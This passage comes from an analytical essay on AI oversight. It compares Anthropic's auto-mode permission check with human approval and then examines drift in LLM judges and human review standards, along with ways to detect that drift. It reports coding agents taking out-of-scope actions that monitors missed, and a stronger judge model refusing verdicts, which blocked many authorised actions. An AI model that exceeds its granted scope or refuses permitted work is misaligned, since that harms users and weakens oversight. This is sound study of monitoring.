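If either the check or the tester could have stopped a command, they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, only about half a percentage point more than the check alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so they were least useful where the check failed.

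Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed flat. The testers probably got used to approving. But testers who click quickly reach 50 prompts sooner, so part of the drop could come from a difference in which testers got that far.

The experiment's biggest weakness is that the testers weren't working on their own code. A developer with a real database to lose has more reason to read the prompt and knows what the project contains. The testers may also have assumed nothing in a test environment could do much harm. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful than usual.

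Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it was testing its own product. It reports that Team and Enterprise adopters who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. An independent team could repeat the experiment fairly easily, preferably with developers working on their own projects.

Anthropic examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, its percentage would be lower even if it caused just as much harm.

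### False alarms

A check that blocked everything would catch every dangerous command, so interpreting the 89% also requires the false-alarm rate, the share of acceptable actions that the check blocks. Anthropic gives no such rate for the tester experiment. In March it had reported a rate of 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. Most users could tolerate that rate, since Claude can usually find another way to do the task. But that test used different actions, and Anthropic has since changed the check.

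Independent researchers found far more errors on vaguer requests. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested three coding agents on tasks such as deleting old experiment files, where the request didn't say whose files to delete. Claude Code's permission check approved 13 of the 24 actions that went outside the intended scope and blocked 19 of the 52 that stayed within it. It was also inconsistent, approving 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 out-of-scope actions on three occasions.

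The researchers then added a sentence stating the scope and resubmitted the same actions. The check's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-alarm rate from 42% to 2%. Most of the original errors therefore came from missing information. The benchmark tasks are deliberately hard to interpret, so the original rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary use. But users also write vague requests, and a user who knows whose files she meant could catch a mistake that the check can't recognise.

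Yang and colleagues also tried a stronger model in Claude Code's check. The check then missed only one of the 24 actions, down from 10, but its false alarms on a separate set of 224 authorised actions rose from 23 to 134. The stronger model had refused to give any second-stage verdicts, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

### The average user as the standard

Anthropic says it tested whether auto mode was "as safe or safer than an average user clicking through prompts". This is a sensible comparison for a company choosing a default, because the automated check would mostly replace that kind of review. If users let most dangerous commands through, keeping the prompts because an ideal reviewer would catch those commands would leave actual users less safe.

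But a user who is "clicking through" has already largely stopped reviewing. In March, Anthropic compared auto mode with both no checks and careful approval, and conceded that careful approval might be better. By August, it mainly compared auto mode with typical approval. It still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, so it hadn't concluded that auto mode was better than careful review.

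Tiredness can't explain most of the gap between the testers and the check, because the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. Perhaps they weren't reading the prompts, didn't understand the commands, or didn't care what happened in a test environment. Rest breaks would do little about any of these. Clearer prompts might help people understand the commands, and testing people on their own code might make them care more about what happens.

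People can do much better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. In one group, 34 people approved or refused each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. They blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those it required.

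These figures aren't directly comparable with Anthropic's, since Yan's prompts were in plain language and some of the unwanted actions were fairly harmless, like calling the airport to confirm a flight. Bad requests were also common, and people tend to miss them more often when they are rare. Still, 13.6% shouldn't be treated as the natural limit of human oversight.

Showing people fewer prompts may not be enough to improve their judgment. In another of Yan's groups, a model automatically allowed eight of the 18 actions and sent participants the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. They blocked 53.9% of the unwanted actions, slightly less than the people who decided on all 18.

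### What attentive experts would add

Comparing the AI check with attentive experts would show how much protection careful human review can offer and whether the check matches it. The experts could be developers who judge a few actions at a time on projects they know well, with enough time to look up what each command does. The developers and the check should judge the same mix of dangerous, ambiguous and harmless actions, so that researchers can compare their misses and false alarms.

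If the experts caught 70% of the clearly dangerous commands, the check, at 89%, would beat careful review too, and it would be hard to argue for having people review such commands instead. If the experts caught 98%, they would miss two in every 100 and the check would miss 11. Auto mode might still be the right default, because nobody can review hundreds of prompts a day that carefully. But users would know how much protection they were giving up, and companies could decide which actions an expert should review.

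Ambiguous actions might matter more than clearly dangerous ones. Anthropic's testers saw clearly dangerous commands, which a reviewer can often recognise without knowing what the user wanted. An expert probably has the greatest advantage when an ordinary-looking command affects the wrong files, but the experiment didn't measure this.

### Better oversight, or a lower bar

The simplest interpretation of the change is that oversight improved. Under the old default, a person was supposed to approve each consequential action, but many users had switched the prompts off and most of the others approved nearly everything. An automated check that reads every command it receives is better than a human reviewer who doesn't read them all. Anthropic found that the automated check did as well as or better than manual review on every measure tested.

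A less favourable interpretation is that, much as in Vaughan's account of NASA, human review deteriorated first and Anthropic then used that weaker review as its standard. The growth in rules that skip prompts and the drop from 17% to 5% within a session both support this interpretation. But nobody measured how carefully the same users reviewed commands in 2025, so their standard may have been low all along.

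If human review did deteriorate, the product was probably part of the reason. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so designers shouldn't treat them as a stable preference. Anthropic also blames habit, and says developers had to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to prompts. Developers might have set a higher standard for AI approval to meet if the product had prompted them less often and explained the consequences better, though Yan's results give some reason to doubt that fewer prompts alone would have been enough.

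Both interpretations can be true. Anthropic changed the default openly and gave its reasons, so the change was a revision, but the inattention behind its choice of comparison had built up without anyone choosing it. Oversight may have improved since July while the standard for calling it good enough fell.

This lower standard could matter more later, because a comparison with the average user has no fixed minimum. Most users now see few prompts, so they may get worse at judging them. If the average user caught only 5% of dangerous commands next year, a company could truthfully say that a check that caught 20% was safer than the average user, even though it would miss seven times as many as the present check. So far, Anthropic has been strengthening its check. After it made improvements in response to tests by the outside safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate on Apollo's simulated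 attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

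## How AI judges and human standards can drift together

Like the users it is compared with, an AI judge can change over time. Its scores depend on what else is in its prompt and on which version of the model is running. People who see those scores may adjust their own standards to match, and if developers then use those people's labels to build the next judge, human and AI standards could move together.

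### What else the judge sees

AI judges are prone to anchoring, as people are. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts out of 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The prompt always included the task, the text and the scoring guide, and sometimes also a note that called the text a revision and gave an earlier score. The researchers picked that score at random, always below 4, so it contained no information about the text.

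Across about 185,000 valid scores, seven of the eight judges scored the same texts lower when they saw the note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell most, by 0.71 points, and its pass rate fell by 22 percentage points. Every earlier score was a failing score, so the experiment can't show whether a high earlier score would make a judge lenient.

The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on marketing messages that an older AI classifier had labelled wrongly. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the old label and 11.3% when it did. This suggests that one AI's verdict can anchor another AI that checks it, much as it can anchor a human checker. Telling GPT-4.1 to ignore the old information helped in a related test with labels but not in a test with numerical scores.

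Judges also react to other AI systems' opinions. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, had AI agents answer questions, read six responses attributed to named people, and answer again. Six AI judges then rated the revised answers out of 5, with and without seeing those responses. On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B rated answers higher when the six responses it saw were all right and lower when they were all wrong. Four other judges did the reverse, and one judge's ratings hardly changed. Perhaps some judges treat correct responses as support for an answer, while others use them to find its faults, but the experiment didn't test this.

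The judges weren't very good at recognising correct answers unaided. The four open models among them rated correct answers 1.59 points above wrong ones. The difference grew to 3.30 points when they had the correct answer to compare with. Most of the models in this study were small, so stronger judges might do better.

### Lenient in one field, harsh in another

An AI judge can rank work sensibly and still score all of it too high. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading models to explain which kinds of shop carry the most payment risk, such as fraud and refunds. Each model then scored all five explanations out of 10, including its own. Twenty-six payment-industry experts also scored the explanations out of 10, without knowing which model had written each one.

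The AI judges' scores averaged 0.46 points above the experts'. Hiding the models' names reduced the difference only to 0.43. The judges were more generous than the experts in 23 of the 25 pairings of judge and author. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its own explanation 1.14 points above the experts' average, whereas GPT-5.1 scored its own almost exactly as the experts did. The study covered only five explanations and doesn't establish whether the experts scored at the right level. Payment records could be used to check whether an explanation identified risky shops, but not whether it deserved an 8 or a 9.

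AI judges mostly grade student essays too harshly. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models scored 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Eleven scored below the human reference, and the average across all 12 was about 88 points below it. The human scores came from online correction services that don't document their raters, so the reference is imperfect. But 11 of the models also scored English essays that two trained people had marked, and all 11 gave lower scores than those people did.

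One difference between the studies is that AI wrote the payment explanations and students wrote the essays. If AI judges favour prose that resembles their own, they would be most lenient when assessing other AI systems, as they must do in oversight. Nobody has tested that explanation on the two tasks together, and the tasks differ in many other ways.

### Replacing the judge

Developers replace judges often, because they want the newest model or because a provider retires the old one. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays:

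| Old judge and new judge | Change in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 |

A school that switched its grader from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 would have seen its students' average drop by 133 points even though they wrote just as well as before. A company could misread its own scores in the same way. Li (2026) points out in *Who Drifted* that when a provider silently updates a judge, a falling score could mean that either the product or the judge changed.

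A more lenient judge isn't necessarily worse. Nova Lite had been much harsher than the human reference, so the 125-point rise brought its successor closer to the human reference. The changes also go in different directions and average only about −11 points.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested the common belief that newer judges are stricter by having older and newer versions of three models score the same machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation, and the newer Gemma model was perhaps slightly stricter. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score but wrote a different, specific justification for each. Switching to it from the older version would have largely changed which proposals were picked as the best 30%. Giving both versions of a judge the same background facts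 did little to bring their scores together, so the shifts probably didn't come from differences in background knowledge.

### From AI verdicts to human labels and back

Human standards can follow these judges only if AI verdicts influence human labels, those labels shape the next judge, and people see the new judge's verdicts. Companies have documented all three practices, but not always in the same system.

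#### People label with AI help

Schroeder's crowdworkers accepted most of the labels GPT-4 suggested, including many that unaided workers would have left out. Developers give labellers similar help. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends showing human raters model-written critiques, though it warns that raters might always defer to a persuasive explanation.

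At the Chinese company Skywork AI, labellers compare pairs of chatbot answers to help build reward models, which are AI judges that score another model's answers during training. The labellers may consult leading chatbots but must not rely entirely on them (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). The company still counts the results as human annotation. It hasn't published a comparison with labels people made without chatbots, so it's unknown how far the chatbots moved the labellers' standards.

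This kind of help doesn't always pass on the AI's errors. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answered 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two leading answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where the AI was right, and where it was wrong, they did no worse than people without help.

#### Their labels shape the next judge

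Skywork uses its human labels as examples for language models that label many more pairs, and to decide which version of the reward model to keep. After eight rounds, the AI models sort tens of millions of further pairs without human involvement. The resulting reward models beat earlier open ones on seven benchmarks. Some of these test whether answers are correct, so the method seems to produce more than a taste shared by the human and AI labelers.

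The *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommendation system whose developers compare their AI judge with fresh expert annotations at each major update. If the judge has become much worse, they train it further on those annotations. They do this to keep the judge in line with people, which works only as long as the people's own standards are sound.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that judges trained on human evaluations inevitably inherit the biases in them. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) argues that if an AI has anchored the annotators, training a judge on their labels compounds the errors. That is plausible, but neither paper measures it.

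#### The new judge's verdicts return to people

Meta has described a system with all three links. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) explains how the company evaluates AI agents that talk to businesses' customers. An AI judge and a human reviewer first label a conversation independently. If they disagree, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, then decides. Meta adds some of these decisions to the reference sets it uses to test later judges and its own reviewers.

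Labeling independently protects the first reviewer against anchoring, but the second reviewer doesn't have that protection, and she sees the disputed cases, which are the most likely to move a standard. Meta also used its reference sets to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. This takes reviewers off work they do badly if the sets are right, but it could remove people who still apply the older standard if the judge's reasoning has shifted the sets.

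The following table separates what developers do from what researchers have shown about its effects.

| Link | Documented practice | Effect on standards |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdicts or advice influence human labels | Liu and colleagues; Luo and Gao | Measured in experiments, but not in these companies' systems |
| Human labels train or calibrate the next judge | Liu and colleagues; *RecGPT Technical Report*; Luo and Gao | Assumed for language-model judges that a shifted human standard carries over |
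| The new judge's verdicts reach the labellers | Luo and Gao | Assumed that this shifts labellers' standards again, round after round |

### An illustration with two equations

A small model shows what could happen if all three links worked. It is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated its numbers from data. Let h be the human standard and m the judge's standard, with higher values meaning more lenient. In each round, people see the judge's verdicts and move a fraction α of the way towards its standard:

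h' = (1 − α)h + αm

Developers then build a new judge, which moves a fraction β of the way towards the new human standard. Something in the process also makes each new judge more lenient by a constant amount δ:

m' = (1 − β)m + βh' + δ

To see where this leads, let g be the gap between them, m − h. The human equation can be rewritten as h' = h + αg, so people move by α times the gap. Subtracting h' from m' gives

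g' = (1 − β)(m − h') + δ

and since m − h' = g − αg = (1 − α)g,

g' = (1 − α)(1 − β)g + δ.

The gap stops changing when g' = g, which happens at

g = δ / [1 − (1 − α)(1 − β)].

With α = 0.3, β = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the gap is 0.1 / (1 − 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.1 / 0.65, or about 0.154. But the human standard still rises by α times the gap each round, or about 0.3 × 0.154 = 0.046. The judge's standard rises at the same rate because the gap is constant. The equations set no upper limit on either standard, though on a real scale both would eventually reach the top score.

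Someone who checked only the agreement between the people and the judge would therefore see a small, stable difference, whether their standards had risen a little or a lot. Agreement figures can still be useful when a judge changes. In four of Sunkavalli's five replacements, agreement with the human scores also clearly changed because those scores stayed fixed, whereas in the model the human scores change too.

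#### Adding a fixed reference

Now suppose people also give some weight, γ, to a reference standard a that never changes. They might regularly compare their verdicts with old ones that people made without AI. The human equation becomes

h' = (1 − α − γ)h + αm + γa.

If both standards settle, then h' = h and m' = m. The judge's equation then requires β(m − h) = δ, so the gap is δ/β, or 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The human equation requires the pull from the judge to equal the pull from the reference:

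α(m − h) = γ(h − a)

With γ = 0.2, this gives 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.2 × (h − a), so the human standard stops 0.3 above a and the judge stops 0.5 above a. The reference limits the drift but doesn't remove it, and doubling the reference's weight would halve the remaining human shift.

This table follows both versions from a start at 0, with the reference also at 0:

| Round | Human, no reference | Judge, no reference | Gap | Human, with reference | Judge, with reference | Gap |
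|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.20 |

After 20 rounds, the people and the judge agree more closely in the version without a reference, but both have drifted much further. A company that chose the process with the best agreement would wrongly choose the version without a reference.

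### How much depends on the assumptions

#### A constant push towards leniency

The endless rise depends on δ being positive in every round, and the evidence for that is weak. Wang and colleagues measured a 0.46-point gap between judges and experts at one moment, not how much each new judge adds. If δ were zero and a judge started 0.46 points too lenient, the model's human standard would still rise without anyone choosing it, but it would stop after about 0.21 points.

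The replacement studies suggest that δ changes sign. If each new judge were equally likely to be 0.1 more lenient or 0.1 stricter, the human standard would typically end up about 0.2 from its starting point after 25 rounds, in either direction. A constant push of 0.1 would raise it by about 1.1. Varying pushes therefore cause much less drift, but they don't cancel exactly, and without a reference nothing brings the standard back.

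A constant push, δ, could come from training. If a company rewards a judge for approving work quickly, or users complain more about blocked actions than about bad ones that were approved, each new judge might be a little more lenient. Pressure from people harmed by bad approvals would make δ negative. Under the same equations, both standards would then get stricter without limit.

#### People who don't go back

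The model also assumes that people start each round from the standard they reached in the last one. If they partly return to their own earlier standard between rounds, that earlier standard works like the reference a and stops the drift. Vicente and Matute found that people kept making an AI's mistake for some minutes after the AI was switched off, but nobody has shown that the effect lasts for the months between one judge and the next.

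Even if reviewers have short memories, staff turnover could carry a shifted standard forward. A new reviewer has no earlier standard of her own for the task, and if she learns from reference labels that earlier reviewers made with the judge's help, she starts from the shifted standard.

#### Checkable answers

Some tasks have right answers that can correct a judge directly. A program either passes a good test or fails it, and Guerra's judges were much better at separating right from wrong when they had the correct answer. Suppose that checkable tasks pull each new judge a fraction k of the way towards a correct standard t:

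m' = (1 − β − k)m + βh' + kt + δ

The human standard stops moving only when h = m, and the judge's standard then stops when k(m − t) = δ. With k = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, both stop 0.5 above t. The correction ends the drift, but it leaves people and the judge agreeing on a standard that is too lenient. Correcting a judge on mathematics may also do little to improve its verdicts on whether an essay is persuasive or a risky action is acceptable.

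#### Several judges

A company could show people the average verdict of several AI judges. If some are too lenient and others too strict, their errors will partly cancel. Guerra's judges reacted to peers in opposite directions, so an average would reduce that effect.

It would help much less where the judges lean the same way. Wang's five judges came from five companies, and nearly all of their verdicts were more generous than the experts'. All but one of Sunkavalli's judges were too harsh on the Brazilian essays. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that repeating verdicts adds little when the errors are correlated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that when AI systems evaluate each other in chains with no outside standard, shared preferences, such as favoring fluency over accuracy, can grow stronger.

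### Evidence of a whole loop

The closest experiment is the first one in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy on average. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image classifier on these answers, which then labeled groups "more sad" 65% of the time.

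New participants then did the task and saw the classifier's answer after giving their own. Before they saw any of the classifier's answers, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While they worked with it, 56.3% of the answers they gave before seeing the classifier's were "more sad", rising to 61.4% by the last block. The bias didn't grow when people took the classifier's place in the chain.

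The experiment also shows where a push like δ might come from. The classifier reproduced a slight tilt towards "sad" without enlarging it when the training labels were otherwise accurate. When the labels were random apart from the same tilt, it answered "more sad" every time, because the tilt was the only pattern it could use. A judge trained on inconsistent human labels might exaggerate a small shared leniency in the same way. When people worked with an accurate AI instead, their judgments improved.

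The researchers didn't train a second classifier on the new participants' answers, though, so the experiment can't show whether the bias would have kept growing, settled or faded. It also used a simple image classifier and a task with right answers.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) mathematically models repeated rounds in which a group of people and one AI learn from each other while trying to estimate an unknown quantity. Everyone keeps making their own observations, but each side also treats the other's opinion as independent evidence, so the same observation gets counted repeatedly. Trust is measured on a scale where 1 means trusting someone as much as oneself. In the model, the group becomes certain of a wrong answer if the number of people, multiplied by their trust in the AI and by its trust in them, exceeds 1. With 100 people, this happens when both trust levels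 are only a little above 0.1.

This happens without a constant push and despite a steady supply of honest observations, because confidence in the shared opinion grows exponentially while each person's own evidence grows only linearly. In the two-equation model, a reference works because people never give it less weight. Qiu's result suggests that the reference would stop working if people became so sure of the shared standard that they dismissed the old labels as out of date.

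Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of a loop in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The variety of concepts in users' messages fell suddenly after the release of some new GPT versions and stayed lower, though in some cases it increased over time. This is only indirect evidence, because a new version may also attract different users or tasks, and the conversations weren't oversight judgments.

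Meta's system has run for several rounds, and its standards seem to have improved at first. Independent auditors scored the reviewers and the judge by the share of true cases they caught minus the share of false alarms. Over four and a half months, the judge's score rose by 0.17 to 0.55, depending on what it was checking for, and the reviewers' score rose by 0.11 to 0.16. Meta changed its guidelines, judges and training during that time, so the rise can't be credited to the loop alone.

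Both then stayed roughly level for ten weeks. After that, the reviewers' labels always matched the auditors'. Luo and Gao say this makes the reviewers' accuracy "unmeasurable rather than perfect". The reviewers may have become very good, or they and the auditors may have come to share the same mistakes. Meta keeps a separate, unchanging set of expert labels, but uses it to test new judges. Testing the reviewers on the same set, without showing them the judge's verdicts, would help tell these explanations apart.

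## How to detect drift and keep a human reference point

Finding out whether Meta's reviewers and auditors had both become accurate or had drifted together requires keeping something fixed, such as the cases, the people judging them, or how much of an AI's verdicts those people see. Examination boards have worked on this problem for much longer than AI developers, because many examiners have to apply one standard to new answers every year.

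### Designs that can show a moved standard

#### The same cases, years later

The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tests American schoolchildren, has current scorers re-mark answers from earlier years. For example, NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items* records that scorers in 2020 re-marked nine-year-olds' answers to a 2012 reading test. Higher scores among the children of 2020 than among those of 2012 could mean that the children read better or that the scorers had become more generous. Because the old answers hadn't changed, a clear rise in their scores would have to come from the scoring.

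*Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato) calls this trend scoring and describes several ways to choose the answers. The choice can affect the result. Suppose researchers pick equal numbers of answers from every original mark, even though top marks were rare. Some of those top answers got their marks by luck, and a second scorer will tend to mark them lower, so the average can fall even if nobody has become stricter. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows that two common statistics, the share of exact agreement and the t-test, can mislead for similar reasons. Reweighting the sample gives them the right value on average but doesn't guarantee that the usual significance tests work.

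A journal could do the same with AI-edited manuscripts. It could keep 200 from 2023 with the editors' verdicts, and have today's editors judge them without seeing those verdicts. Because the manuscripts would be the same, changes in authors or chatbots couldn't explain a difference between the two sets of verdicts. The comparison wouldn't show whether individual editors had changed their minds or new editors had replaced them. Editors might also recognise the chatbot prose of 2023 and judge it more leniently because of its age.

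#### Old work hidden among new

Exam boards in England avoid that last problem by not telling examiners which answers are part of a check. Before on-screen marking starts, senior examiners choose some real answers, agree on a definitive mark for each and decide how far an examiner may differ from it, according to *Exam marking how technology is improving the quality of marking* (2018) by Ofqual, the exams regulator. The boards then mix these "seeds" into each examiner's work. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* (2016) says that seeds typically make up about 5% of an examiner's work, and that the examiner sees neither the definitive mark nor any sign that the answer is a seed.

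Seeding prevents examiners from taking extra care only when they know someone is checking. But the boards choose new seeds after each exam, and the current senior examiners set the marks, so seeding can detect an examiner drifting from the senior examiners' standard but not a change in the standard itself. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics an update* found that marking consistency was relatively stable between 2013 and 2017, which would also be true if all the examiners had become more lenient together. Hiding some answers from 2013 among those of 2017 would have tested whether they had.

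Researchers who have looked for scoring drift across test dates have found little. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that mathematics scoring was fairly stable and that scorers became slightly harsher on short English answers. On essays, they became harsher about some qualities and more lenient about others. The total effect on a student's result was less than one point, on scales 432 to 582 points wide. Measurement Incorporated is a test-scoring company, so it has an interest in this result. Still, trained people with a detailed scoring guide can apparently apply a standard quite consistently, but people who approve an AI's output may have neither the training nor the guide.

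Hidden repeats also work for expert opinions. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas in two rounds, usually a few weeks apart. Each round contained six AI-generated ideas and one human idea, and participants didn't know the human idea would appear in both. Their ratings of it rose by an average of 0.44 points out of 10, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift.

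Individual ratings were much noisier. One researcher's rating would have had to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that her opinion had changed. A single repeated item can therefore help track a group's opinion, but it is almost useless for tracking one reviewer's.

#### The same people over time

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors write a prompt, read answers from two unnamed AI models, and vote for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million of these votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that hadn't changed. Overall, 17.1% of the votes were "both are bad", and for the same pair that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

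People who kept voting for at least a month became stricter by 1.90 points a month, so new visitors with higher standards can't fully explain the trend. New visitors were also stricter, starting with their first vote. The site identifies voters by network address, so it might count an office as one person, but that probably wouldn't create such a steady trend.

Someone who watched only the total for the whole site would have missed the change almost entirely. Across all models, 19.4% of votes were "both are bad" in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, because the newer models were much better and visitors' standards rose about as fast.

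Standards became stricter here, which is consistent with people judging each answer against the AI they are used to. Visitors were no harsher just after seeing a strong model, so the change doesn't seem to be a simple reaction to the last case. This is some evidence against applying Wilson's account of Levari's dot results to chatbots, because that account relies on each item influencing the next judgment.

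Comparisons were more stable than verdicts. When visitors chose one of the two answers in 2024, they picked the stronger model as often in August as in January. But an overseer can't rely on comparisons alone, because both commands that a coding agent might run could be dangerous.

The main weakness is that visitors wrote their own prompts, which may have become harder. Chen and colleagues controlled for language, difficulty and several other features, and found a rise of 1.30 points a month even on easy, single-turn English prompts. But they couldn't compare verdicts on identical questions, because the data contain no prompt or answer text.

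#### People with more and less exposure to AI

None of these designs shows that AI caused a change. *Technohybridism* distinguishes change due to machines from change that would have happened anyway. Estimating the latter requires a comparison group, which Chatbot Arena lacked. The average quality of its models rose almost exactly in step with time, so anything else that grew over those months would fit the votes equally well.

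Suppose a company randomly assigns its reviewers to two groups, and both flag 80% of the bad items in a fixed set. For six months one group sees an AI's verdicts and the other doesn't. Everyone then judges the set again without AI. If the first group now flags 60% and the second 75%, five points of the first group's 20-point fall would have happened anyway, and the AI's verdicts account for the other 15. If the groups share an office, the first may influence the second, and 15 points will then underestimate the AI's effect.

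Chen and colleagues propose a similar experiment, in which people use stronger or weaker AI, rate the same saved answers, and rate them again after a delay. The delayed rating would show whether any shift lasts.

### A laxer standard or a less able reviewer

When a reviewer starts missing more bad items, her standard may have become laxer, or she may have become worse at telling good from bad. These need different remedies. Reminding her of the standard might correct the first, while the second calls for practice, more time or better information. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, separates them by using two rates. H is the share of bad items she flags, and F is the share of good items she wrongly flags. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c):

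d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, 80% of the curve lies below 0.84, so z(0.8) = 0.84, and z(0.2) = −0.84.

Suppose the reviewer at first flags 80% of bad items and 20% of good ones. Her sensitivity is 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68, and her criterion is 0, which means that she leans neither way. A year later, she flags only 60% of bad items. What this means depends on the good ones:

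| | Bad items flagged | Good items flagged | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Later, with a laxer standard | 60% | 8% | 1.66 | 0.58 |
| Later, with less skill | 60% | 36% | 0.61 | 0.05 |

In the middle row, z(0.6) = 0.25 and z(0.08) = −1.41, so her sensitivity is 1.66, almost the same as before. She can still tell good from bad but wants more evidence before she objects. In the last row, z(0.36) = −0.36, and her sensitivity falls to 0.61. She misses as many bad items as in the middle row but raises far more false alarms.

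A single accuracy figure can hide the difference or even reverse it. If 5% of the items are bad, the reviewer is right 80% of the time at first and 90% of the time with the laxer standard (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.92). A company that rewarded accuracy would therefore reward her for adopting the laxer standard, even though she misses twice as many bad items with it.

#### When a laxer standard is correct

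A shift in the criterion isn't always a mistake. The best criterion depends on how common bad items are and what each kind of error costs. In simplified form, *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives it as

β* = (good items / bad items) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

where each cost includes the benefit of the right answer that the reviewer failed to give. She should flag an item if it looks at least β* times more typical of bad items than of good ones. In the same model, a reviewer's actual ratio is e raised to the power d′ × c, which is about 2.6 for the laxer reviewer in the table. If both errors cost the same, her standard is right when good items outnumber bad ones by 2.6 to 1. It would be far too lax if a miss meant a deleted database and a false alarm meant a ten-second delay.

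#### An AI overseer whose criterion moved

AI judges can also change their criterion while keeping their skill. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked five models to accept or reject restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the user's requirements. The models always saw the customer reviews that revealed the error. The researchers varied the account they gave of how the recommending AI had supposedly checked its work, and whether each review was labeled with the name of the restaurant it described.

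When the reviews had no labels, the overseers' accuracy fell from 0.80 with no account to 0.70 with a detailed walkthrough and a special claim of verification. They still caught nearly every error, but they rejected 60% of correct recommendations, up from 39%. Their criterion became stricter, moving from −0.94 to −1.58, and their sensitivity didn't fall. Someone who saw only the accuracy might have bought a more capable model, when the problem was that the overseers rejected too much correct work.

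This was an average over five quite different models. One model's rejection rate for correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96%, while two Anthropic models changed much less. Labelling the reviews reduced false alarms in all five models, but false alarms still rose as the account became more detailed in the three models other than those two. Overseers caught so many errors that the exact sensitivity is uncertain, and harder errors might have given a different result.

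#### How many items it takes

These measures need more data than a typical spot check provides. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 known bad items, then 12 of another 20 a year later, a difference that large would arise by chance more than 20% of the time. With 100 items each time, a fall from 80 to 60 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The formulas also fail at rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of items caught and 1 to the total, so a reviewer who catches all ten bad items counts as catching 10.5 out of 11, or 95%.

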